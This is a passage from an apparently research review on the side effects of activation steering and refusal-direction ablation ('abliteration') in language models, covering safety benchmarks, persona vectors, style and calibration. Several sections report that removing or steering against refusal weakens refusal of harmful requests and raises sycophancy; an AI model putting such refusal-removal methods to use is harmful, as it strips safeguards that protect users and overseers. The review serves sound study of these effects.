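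The average could also hide a much more noticeable change on one set of prompts. Each entry averages six sets, so a change of 1.2 points in replies to upset users and no change elsewhere would give 0.2. Ong and colleagues' data can't reliably distinguish this from a small change across all six sets. On Gemma-3-4B, they subtracted each pair's average change and compared what was left for each prompt set across two halves of the prompts, which gave a correlation of only 0.28.

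These results depend on the judge giving higher scores to responses that people would say show more of the behaviour. The researchers checked this for 15 behaviours, with 20 responses each, and set a rank correlation of 0.70 as the standard. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. They met the standard for detecting harmful intent, empathy, using analogies and keeping explanations simple for novices. They were below it for initiative, giving examples, explaining prerequisites, punchy writing and minimal answers, which are the behaviours that define the elaboration pattern.

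With only 20 responses for each behaviour, some of the low correlations may be noise. The high correlations are also weak evidence, because the human rater was correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The second LLM judge's close agreement shows that the scores don't depend on one model's quirks, but two language models could share a mistaken idea of what initiative looks like. There is good evidence that steering changes judged behaviour in a repeatable way, but much weaker evidence that people would perceive the same changes at the same size.

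### Side effects on safety tests

Few of the 67 behaviours concern what a model believes or how it treats a user, and none covers sycophancy, political views or prejudice. Siu and colleagues cover these in their benchmark, SteeringSafety, which draws on 18 datasets. They steered their three main models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias.

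The researchers compared five methods. Three compute the vector as a difference of means, and two use the main axis along which the activations vary. Three of the five add the vector to the activations, and the other two remove or reset the component along it. For each model and goal, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on a separate set of examples, usually after filtering out vectors that changed responses to neutral prompts too much.

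The benchmark has two summary measures. Effectiveness is the improvement on the datasets that test the steered behaviour. Entanglement summarises the changes on the n datasets that test anything else. If y is a model's score on dataset d before steering and y′ its score afterwards,

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling, and it gives large changes extra weight. If steering lowers the scores on five datasets by 2 points each, entanglement is 2. If it lowers one score by 10 points and leaves the other four unchanged, the average change is the same but entanglement is √(100/5) ≈ 4.5.

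The next table gives the entanglement that Siu and colleagues found, in percentage points, combined over the methods and the three models.

| Measured behaviour | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
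| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning scores changed by about one point whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Developers typically check for damage with this kind of benchmark, and here they would have missed nearly all the other changes in the table. The result doesn't show that steering leaves a model's reasoning intact, because the models had to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first. Scores also changed little in an extra test on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, by at most 6.1 points, or 11 of 180 questions. But the unsteered models scored only 26–36% on that test, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

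The social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and trying to befriend the user. They changed most when the researchers steered against refusal, almost entirely for the worse. Sycophancy and attempts at friendship consistently became more common. The same steering had mixed effects on honesty, but the improvements outweighed the harm. Under one of the methods, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B became less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it.

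Across all goals, 515 of 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were exactly zero. The harmful changes were larger on average and made up 84% of squared entanglement. Refusals changed by less than a point on average when the researchers steered against hallucination or bias. This is only limited reassurance, because earlier studies cited by Ong and colleagues found that steering for harmless goals can weaken refusals.

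The effect of steering on moral judgement varied greatly between models. Steering against refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at choosing the morally acceptable answer but barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering directly towards better moral judgement improved Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also made the model more biased and more likely to invent facts.

Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning political statements and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. These results are sensitive to the scoring method. The researchers found no valid answer in 35% of Gemma-2-2B's written responses and 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's, so they compared the probabilities of the two options instead. This shows which option the model leans towards, but a user of the steered model would often have received no usable answer.

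Side effects also depended on the method, even when the goal was the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, Siu and colleagues used two methods to stop the model inventing facts. One also made it contradict supplied texts less often, and the other more often. It therefore makes little sense to ask about the side effects of "steering against hallucination" without specifying the vector.

To compare methods, the researchers divided effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when a method does very little. The best ratio for reducing bias on Qwen-2.5-7B, 8.37, came from a method that had only a small effect on bias. Weak methods can also lower the averages in the table. With three of the five methods for steering against refusal, the models still complied with fewer than 7% of the harmful requests used to choose the settings. The 12.9-point figure for social behaviours includes these weak results,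 so it probably understates the side effects of steering that works.

The measurements of social behaviour are also among the least certain. GPT-4o judged these behaviours from responses of at most 64 tokens, too short for many complete answers. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.71 in earlier work on the same tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures were 0.92 for the judge of refusal and 0.86 for the judge of invented facts. Each social test has only about 110 prompts, so one changed verdict moves a score by 0.9 points. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends rather than precise measurements. That seems right, although a few doubtful verdicts could not account for a 12.9-point change.

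Both studies used small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues repeated their tests on versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and social behaviours were again the most sensitive to steering against refusal.

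## How does steering change a model's style and persona?

Steering one personality trait usually changes others, and it can also make a model's writing more ambiguous or less formal. Making the vectors for different traits perpendicular reduces this only slightly. Prompts that ask for a style also have side effects, so an evaluator who compares steered text only with unsteered text may attribute changes to steering that any way of producing the same trait would cause.

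### Measuring style

A program can compute some features of style directly from the text, such as its length, average word length and lexical density (the share of words that carry content rather than grammar). *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) compared features like these with comprehensibility ratings as steering towards an emotion grew stronger. Lexical density followed the ratings most closely, and word length was only weakly related to them. Trained classifiers can estimate readability and sentiment, but measuring hedging, formality and tone usually requires an LLM judge.

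Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, used a judge to score 15 features of style in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They steered 11 behaviours, such as wealth-seeking and a preference for immediate rewards, using 11 sets of questions. They tested every combination of model, behaviour and feature, and 424 of the 495 tests showed a significant change. Across the 33 tests of each feature, ambiguity rose in 94%, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%, and changes in the use of evidence were similarly mixed. Measuring perplexity would have missed most of this, because its correlation with any of the features was at most 0.38.

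Each test combined steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it. A change that reversed with the direction of steering would mostly have cancelled out, so ambiguity and contradiction probably rose in both directions. That looks more like a general disturbance than an effect specific to each vector. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered text with unsteered text, but not with text steered along random directions, so their results aren't enough to tell which it is. The scores are also rough. For 12 of the 15 features, the judge's agreement with a human about the direction of change averaged only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much higher on the other three features, which were rare.

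### Why length matters

Longer answers have room for more stylistic features, so a vector that only lengthens answers can appear to change many of them. In Adarsh and colleagues' data, the correlation between a feature's score and word count reached 0.6. But length is rarely the whole explanation. Ong and colleagues found that most of the variation in their cross-effect matrix followed a shift in elaboration, yet they attributed at most 19% of the effects they measured to response length itself.

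One way to control for length is to estimate its usual effect from unsteered text, as Ong and colleagues did. Suppose steering adds 100 words and raises judged empathy by 0.4 points, while unsteered answers that are 100 words longer score 0.3 points higher. Length then accounts for 0.3 points of the increase, leaving 0.1. Both the total and the remainder are worth reporting, because a user experiences the full 0.4.

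Truncating long answers is less reliable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which researchers cut training answers at a sentence boundary to match a target length. This kept the opening of each answer, which commits to a position, but removed many of the later hedges and clarifying questions. The shortened text therefore differed in confidence as well as length, and the models trained on it did not write shorter answers.

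### Measuring persona

Researchers often measure persona with questionnaires built on the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) uses the Machine Personality Inventory, which tests language models for these traits with multiple-choice questions. The answers are easy to score, but they measure how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves.

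*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives evidence of a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. The researchers derived some steering vectors from models' descriptions of their attitude to risk and others from their behaviour. When the researchers removed the self-report directions from two kinds of behavioural vector, the vectors kept 97% and 92% of their effect on behaviour. An intervention could therefore change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its behaviour much, or the reverse. Free text scored by a judge is closer to what a user would see, but length and judge error become problems again.

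### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the extraction of trait directions. Given a trait's name and a plain-language description, the pipeline generates prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite, then computes a difference-of-means vector from the responses. The experiments mainly covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These traits can change together even without steering. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reversed the change in personality but could lower the model's MMLU score.

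Anthropic researchers tried preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the training data with less change to its weights toward the trait. The researchers report that this prevented much of the unwanted personality change with little or no loss on MMLU.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) tested how the method affects refusal, using the same two models and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches hallucination, with and without preventative steering. At the highest steering strength, hallucination scores were still between 70% and 95%, but the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination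 vector therefore affected refusal more than hallucination, while MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed.

The increase in refusals of harmful requests is a beneficial side effect. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so some of the increase may come from steering preventing that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and their direction varied between safety tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another test fell. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be noise.

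### Which traits move, and which combine?

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, and small effects on traits the models already showed, such as being resourceful or ethical. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points. The paper didn't systematically test steering in the negative direction, so its results don't show how easily steering could remove a model's good traits.

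Zeng and colleagues then added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell more than 20 points below what they reached alone in 40. All 40 involved two traits that were weak without steering. The traits may interfere with each other, but two vectors at full strength also make a larger total change than one. The study had no norm-matched control to separate these explanations.

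### Perpendicular vectors still interfere

If traits interfere because their vectors overlap, making the vectors perpendicular should reduce the interference. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested this with Big Five vectors on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each trait up and down, gave the models interview-style questionnaires, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is its score when steered up minus its score when steered down, so it can't exceed 4 points.

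The table shows their results averaged over the five steered traits. For each steered trait, the second row uses the largest change among the other four traits.

| | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, perpendicular | Ministral-8B, original | Ministral-8B, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest change in another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

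Steering with the original vectors changed another trait about as much as the intended one. For example, steering Llama-3-8B towards openness raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. With perpendicular vectors, the figures were 2.9 and 3.0. The second figure in each pair is the largest of four changes, so it looks worse than an average would. Steering this strong also pushes the model close to the ends of the scale, and gentler steering might keep the traits more separate. Even so, removing the overlap between vectors removed little of the interference.

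This may be because a steering vector is not the same as the direction later layers use to produce a trait. In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering along (1, 0) changed a behaviour that later layers compute along (0.6, 0.8). The side effect would be the same even if that behaviour's own steering vector were (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). Another explanation, from Bhandari and colleagues, is that the model learned correlated traits from its training data, so steering moves it along a broader social dimension.

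*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, using vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, deference and attitude to risk. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet they all affected the same general tendency to act independently.

Making vectors perpendicular may also reduce fluency. For openness in Llama-3-8B, Bhandari and colleagues report fluency scores of about 4.4 when steering up and 2.8 when steering down, compared with 5.0 and 3.8 for ordinary steering. But the scores for ordinary steering come from their earlier work, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), so differences between the two experiments could explain some of the drop.

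*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), however, reports that interference falls when researchers train each trait's vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Unlike a purely geometric correction, this method accounts for how the vectors act together. The researchers have not yet tested it on models with 70 billion or more parameters.

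### Prompting for a style has side effects too

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 styles that developers often request in prompts. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to be concise, friendly, expert and so on, and had Qwen3-8B compare each answer with one from a prompt that requested no style. Answers from the concise prompt won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no difference.

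The finding in the title therefore comes from prompting. Cho and colleagues used steering only to try to correct such effects. In the experiment below, they prompted Llama-3-8B to be concise and added a steering vector for expertise. Each number is a win rate against the neutral prompt.

| | Conciseness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concise | 81% | 28% |
| Prompt for expert | 48% | 71% |
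| Prompt for both | 48% | 71% |
| Prompt for concise, steer towards expert | 37% | 66% |

Steering restored expertise, but it made the answers less concise than they were without a request for conciseness. Prompting for both expertise and conciseness gave almost the same result as prompting for expertise alone.

Another repair also had a side effect. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to be polite and added a vector for efficiency, the win rate for efficiency rose only from 44% to 46%, but the win rate for politeness rose from 70% to 96%.

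The kind of asymmetry that Ong and colleagues found with steering also occurred with prompting. A prompt for expertise made answers more efficient, but a prompt for efficiency made them less expert.

Cho and colleagues didn't control for length, and their concise answers were much shorter. The judge's ratings may reflect a real loss of expert content, or they may reflect a tendency to rate longer answers as more expert. Human ratings of concise and neutral answers that contain the same facts would help distinguish these explanations.

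### Control and quality in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) compared steering with prompting on a practical task, summarisation. They used 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and measured quality by perplexity, repetition and similarity to reference summaries.

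Stronger steering gave more control but worse summaries. On Llama 3 8B, similarity to the reference summaries was stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and then fell. Steering towards toxicity seriously damaged the summaries above a strength of 1, probably because it worked against the model's safety training. Across models, quality dropped substantially beyond a strength of 2. As strength increased, the summaries first included made-up facts that suited the requested tone, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and then repeated words associated with that tone. Strong steering harmed larger models' summaries less.

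Prompting had almost no effect on quality but gave weaker control than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3 1B averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for optimism. With steering, it averaged 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods gave about equal control. Combining them worked best at moderate strengths. With both, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction with a third of the strength needed for steering alone.

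Braun and colleagues found few side effects on the properties they weren't steering, except that steering towards toxicity also made sentiment more negative. On Qwen 3 32B, steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity, which makes sense because sad news need not be abusive. These results look much better than those of Ong and colleagues or Adarsh and colleagues, but side effects had less chance to appear in the summaries, because the source article determined the content, the prompt set the number of sentences, and the study compared only four properties.

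Whether steering or prompting works better for personas depends on the kind of persona. Bas and Novak compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each behaviour from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 vs. 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 vs. 89.1), which requires specific knowledge as well as style. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average includes the very high strengths they tried, it overstates how much coherence is lost at a well-chosen strength.

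Prompts can also mask a vector's effects. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality instructions consistently overrode steering vectors for the Big Five traits. An audit that uses a strong persona prompt could therefore miss changes that appear without the prompt.

### When is a change of tone a side effect?

Suppose a developer steers a customer-service model towards concise answers and a judge rates them as colder. The judge may be scoring brevity as coldness. To check, the developer can collect unsteered answers of the same lengths and have people rate both sets without knowing which is which. If the judge rates the steered answers as colder than the unsteered ones but people don't, the judge is wrong. If people find both sets cold, the coldness is real but comes with brevity.

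Even a real change may be part of the intended trait. *PERSONA* (2026), for instance, found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, and suggests that writers often describe anxious people as inattentive. A model that imitates nervousness well might then become somewhat careless too. Prompting offers a useful comparison here. The developer can choose a steering strength that makes answers exactly as concise as a prompt does, and then calculate

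excess change = change in warmth from steering − change in warmth from prompting

If steering for conciseness lowers warmth by 0.6 points and prompting for it lowers warmth by 0.4, the excess is −0.2. The shared 0.4 drop probably comes with conciseness, so 0.2 is a better estimate of what steering adds than the full 0.6. Prompts differ in their side effects, so the developer should repeat the comparison with several wordings. Steering with a random vector of the same norm would then show whether the excess is specific to the conciseness vector.

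Whether a change is expected doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A reader would expect a summary steered towards optimism to sound cheerful, but an invented happy event would mislead them. Tone scores can't show whether an event was invented, so the developer also has to check the summary against the original article.

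## Do steering and ablation change a model's confidence and calibration?

Hedging is part of a model's style, but readers also use it to judge how far to trust an answer. Steering and ablation can change how confident a model sounds, and the confidence it states as a number, without changing how often it is right. For example, removing the refusal direction from two models changed their stated confidence on a task that neither had refused. There is much less evidence about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers have improved calibration by steering confidence, but very few have checked how steering for other purposes affects calibration.

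### Four measures of confidence

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked how sure it is, such as "85%". Hedging words, such as "probably" and "might", express doubt without a number. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times.

These measures can give different results. A model might choose the same option in five runs out of five, call it "possibly" right and state a confidence of 90%. In Gemma 3 27B, six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*).

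In their steering experiments, adding a confidence vector at the line break right after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, while adding one at the token from which the model starts its answer had no effect. Many steering methods act on every token, including that line break, so a vector meant for another behaviour could easily change stated confidence too.

A model's hedging can depend on a few internal features. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested 206 prompts that a model had correctly answered with an expression of possibility. Suppressing 20 features specific to such prompts reduced the probability of an uncertainty word from 0.94 to 0.02, and the model stated all 206 answers as facts. Suppressing 20 random features had no effect, and neither did suppressing the 20 features most specific to statements of necessity. This suggests that a model's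 hedging may be easier to remove than its assertiveness.

None of these measures shows whether the model's confidence is justified. For example, Ong and colleagues scored "uncertainty disclosure" as one of their 67 behaviours, but the judge rated whether a response admitted uncertainty, not whether the model had good reason to be uncertain.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

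ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. An ECE of zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its average confidence is 72%. With a single bin, its calibration error is |0.70 − 0.72| = 0.02. If steering then raises average confidence to 90% without changing any answers, the error grows to |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. An accuracy benchmark would show no change, but a user who relies on the stated confidence would expect 10 wrong answers and get 30.

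The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If the model in the example has the same confidence in every answer, its Brier score rises from 0.210 to 0.250.

ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.21. Another model with the same accuracy might assign 90% confidence to each right answer and 20% to each wrong one. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is better, at 0.019. But if the two confidence levels fall in separate bins, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13, which is worse than the first model's.

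ECE also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, the second model's ECE drops from 0.13 to 0.01 because its average confidence of 69% almost matches its accuracy. Researchers commonly use between 10 and 25 bins, so we should be careful when comparing ECE figures from different studies.

### Stock predictions by models without a refusal direction

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) tested whether removing refusal changes how models make unrelated decisions. "Abliteration" is an informal name for permanently ablating a model's refusal direction. The study compared the original and ablated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B.

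Four models received identical prompts to play the research director of an investment fund. Each model read analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. The predictions covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. With five samples for each company and week, each model made 5,400 predictions, for a total of 21,600.

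The original models never refused in their 10,800 calls, so ablation had no refusals to remove and any difference it made was a side effect. The table shows the main differences.

| Change after ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of optimistic calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
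| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions ("although", "despite") per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The 95% confidence intervals are well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Each ablated model was more optimistic than its original in 16 of the 18 weeks. The difference appeared in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market can't explain it.

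Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma, which Fafuła considers the most surprising result. But Qwen's average confidence rose by 11 percentage points, while Gemma's fell by less than one. The interval for Gemma excludes zero, so the fall is probably real, but few users would notice it. Gemma's share of calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less changed more, rising from 16% to 30%.

The results for wording differed from the numerical results. Both ablated models used uncertainty words at a lower rate and concessions at a higher one. Their self-criticisms also became longer, which could account for some of the fall in uncertainty words by diluting them. In Gemma, adding four neutral words to a sentence of 11 or 12 words would produce the whole fall. Added length can't plausibly explain Qwen's much larger fall, because the sentence would have to become more than two and a half times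 as long. Whether ablation reduced expressed doubt overall depends on what counts as doubt. When Fafuła counted uncertainty words and concessions together, the rate rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

Consistency barely changed, with the five samples agreeing in 91–95% of cases in all four models. The ablated Gemma stated slightly less confidence than the original, but it was no more likely to change its answer when asked again.

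General damage to the models probably doesn't explain these effects. The ablated Qwen followed the required output format as well as the original did, yet its confidence changed the most. It also chose longer time horizons more often, with the share of its calls that had a horizon of only one week falling from about 95% to about 55%.

### Did calibration get worse?

Fafuła never compared stated confidence with what the stocks did, so the study measures confidence but not calibration. The results do allow a rough inference about Qwen's calibration. None of the models showed any skill at predicting the market, and nearly all of Qwen's calls already had a confidence above 0.60 before ablation. If Qwen's accuracy stayed near 50%, a rise of 0.109 in average confidence would have increased its one-bin calibration error by the same amount. Fafuła has published all 21,600 decisions, so other researchers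 could check this against historical share prices.

### Two faults in the models' setup

When Fafuła compared unquantized models, the ablated Gemma gave low-confidence answers more often than the original. An earlier pilot had seemed to show ablation removing doubt, since the ablated model sounded less doubtful and no longer gave low-confidence answers. But in the pilot, different tools had quantized the two versions, storing their weights at lower precision.

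The faulty pilot had also made the models look indecisive. Sets of five samples disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the main study. Fafuła attributes most of the difference to the pilot's more complex prompt and to noise from quantization.

Another fault affected the main study through the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into a model's input text. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated template that wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and replaced line breaks with literal characters, so it received different prompts from the original model. Fafuła found the fault by checking the exact text and its token counts, then discarded the whole run and collected the data again with the original template.

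Both faults could have been mistaken for side effects of ablation. This is a serious problem for research on ablated models that others made and shared, so checking a model's provenance is an important part of any audit.

### Limits of the stock study

Both ablated models came from one maker, whose exact procedure isn't fully public. Another maker's ablated versions might behave differently. The study also used only one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. The extra optimism might be specific to financial decisions or part of a general shift towards positive answers.

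Fafuła chose some of the measures after seeing the data. The original plan defined low confidence as 0.45 or less, but almost no calls were that low, so the prediction about them failed. The 0.60 threshold came later. Fafuła also finalized the list of uncertainty words after the run, though the plan called for doing so before. The results on low confidence and wording are therefore weaker evidence than the rise in optimism.

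The study also has no norm-matched control, so it shows that these ablated models differ from their originals, but not that ablating the refusal direction in particular caused the difference.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does include such a control in a different experiment, which injected a concept into a model's activations and measured how well the model could detect it. Ablating the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested. The largest gains ranged from 15 to 58 percentage points, after subtracting false alarms. Ablating a random direction of equal size mostly did not improve detection. The false-alarm rates came from only 10 trials per setting, so the exact gains are uncertain. Detecting an injected concept is also a different task from judging whether an answer is right. But the result makes it more plausible that the refusal direction affects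 how models report on themselves.

### Truthfulness can fall when other scores don't

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries of legal documents. Some models refuse to process descriptions of violent or sexual crimes, or add warnings to them. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ablation could remove these refusals and warnings in Llama-3.3-70B. In these tests, ablation cut refusals from 6.8% to zero and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%, while translation quality hardly changed.

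Most general benchmarks also stayed within a point of their original scores. MMLU fell by 0.7 points and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by 0.2. IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose by 0.5. But TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4. A member of the court's IT staff who tried the ablated model informally found it more verbose.

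TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not calibration. If an overconfident model's accuracy falls by 7.1 points and its confidence stays the same, its overconfidence grows by 7.1 points. If its confidence falls by the same amount, its calibration error may not change. Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell which happened.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a fall in truthfulness, in a 20-billion-parameter model that lost up to 21.8% of its TruthfulQA score as ablation became stronger. The model's GSM8K score didn't change significantly, but one ablated version lost an average of 12.3% across general tasks and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That version's KL divergence on the prompts used to tune the ablation was only 0.10, so a small change in output probabilities on those prompts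 didn't rule out large losses on other tasks. Siu and colleagues found that steering against refusal improved some measures of honesty and worsened others.

### Steering confidence on purpose

Experiments that deliberately steer a model's confidence show that it can change easily. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions and then asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The models often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

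To find out why, the researchers replaced some of these wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones. The model's confidence often dropped sharply. They identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that contributed most to this drop, then averaged the difference in these components' outputs between the two versions of the conversation to get a direction for overconfidence. They subtracted that direction from the outputs of the top 10 components, only at the token just before the model states its confidence. The model had already answered by then, so the intervention couldn't affect accuracy.

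The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions.

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | **0.146** |
| 0.6 | **0.020** | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Moderate steering removed nearly all of the calibration error, though the best strength depends on the measure. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE but worsened the Brier score. Accuracy was the same at both strengths, so the stronger steering probably made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

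The method also works on a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. The benefits were smaller on MMLU, where the unsteered models were already better calibrated.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer instead of the correct one. The model's internal preference for high over low confidence fell almost as much (by 7.7 on their scale, compared with 8.5 for the correct answer). The components therefore seem to respond to whether the model itself gave the answer, not to whether the answer is right. Subtracting the direction lowers confidence in general, which helped these overconfident models but could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

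If the only goal is a calibrated number, there are simpler methods, such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed chance of being right. It needs questions with known answers but doesn't change the model. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than steering in each of four comparisons, with values of 0.008 to 0.036 against 0.020 to 0.103. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform such methods. They wanted evidence that these components cause overconfidence, and the large changes from steering provide it.

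### Confidence and accuracy can move separately

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for directions that track accuracy and stated confidence inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, and another predicted the confidence the model would state. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

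This helps explain how a model's activations can contain a good estimate of its chance of being right while its stated confidence is badly wrong. It also suggests that an intervention could change stated confidence but not accuracy. Miao and Ungar did this by steering while the models rated their confidence without solving the problem. On maths questions, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, and ranged from 23% to 99% as the steering strength went from −0.75 to 0.75.

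The confidence and accuracy directions were no longer separate when the models had to rate their confidence and solve the problem in the same response. Miao and Ungar computed the directions from average differences between high and low cases and found that they opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Steering confidence in this setting also reduced accuracy, and stronger steering reduced it more. A confidence vector can therefore have a side effect on problem-solving, and whether it does may depend on the prompt.

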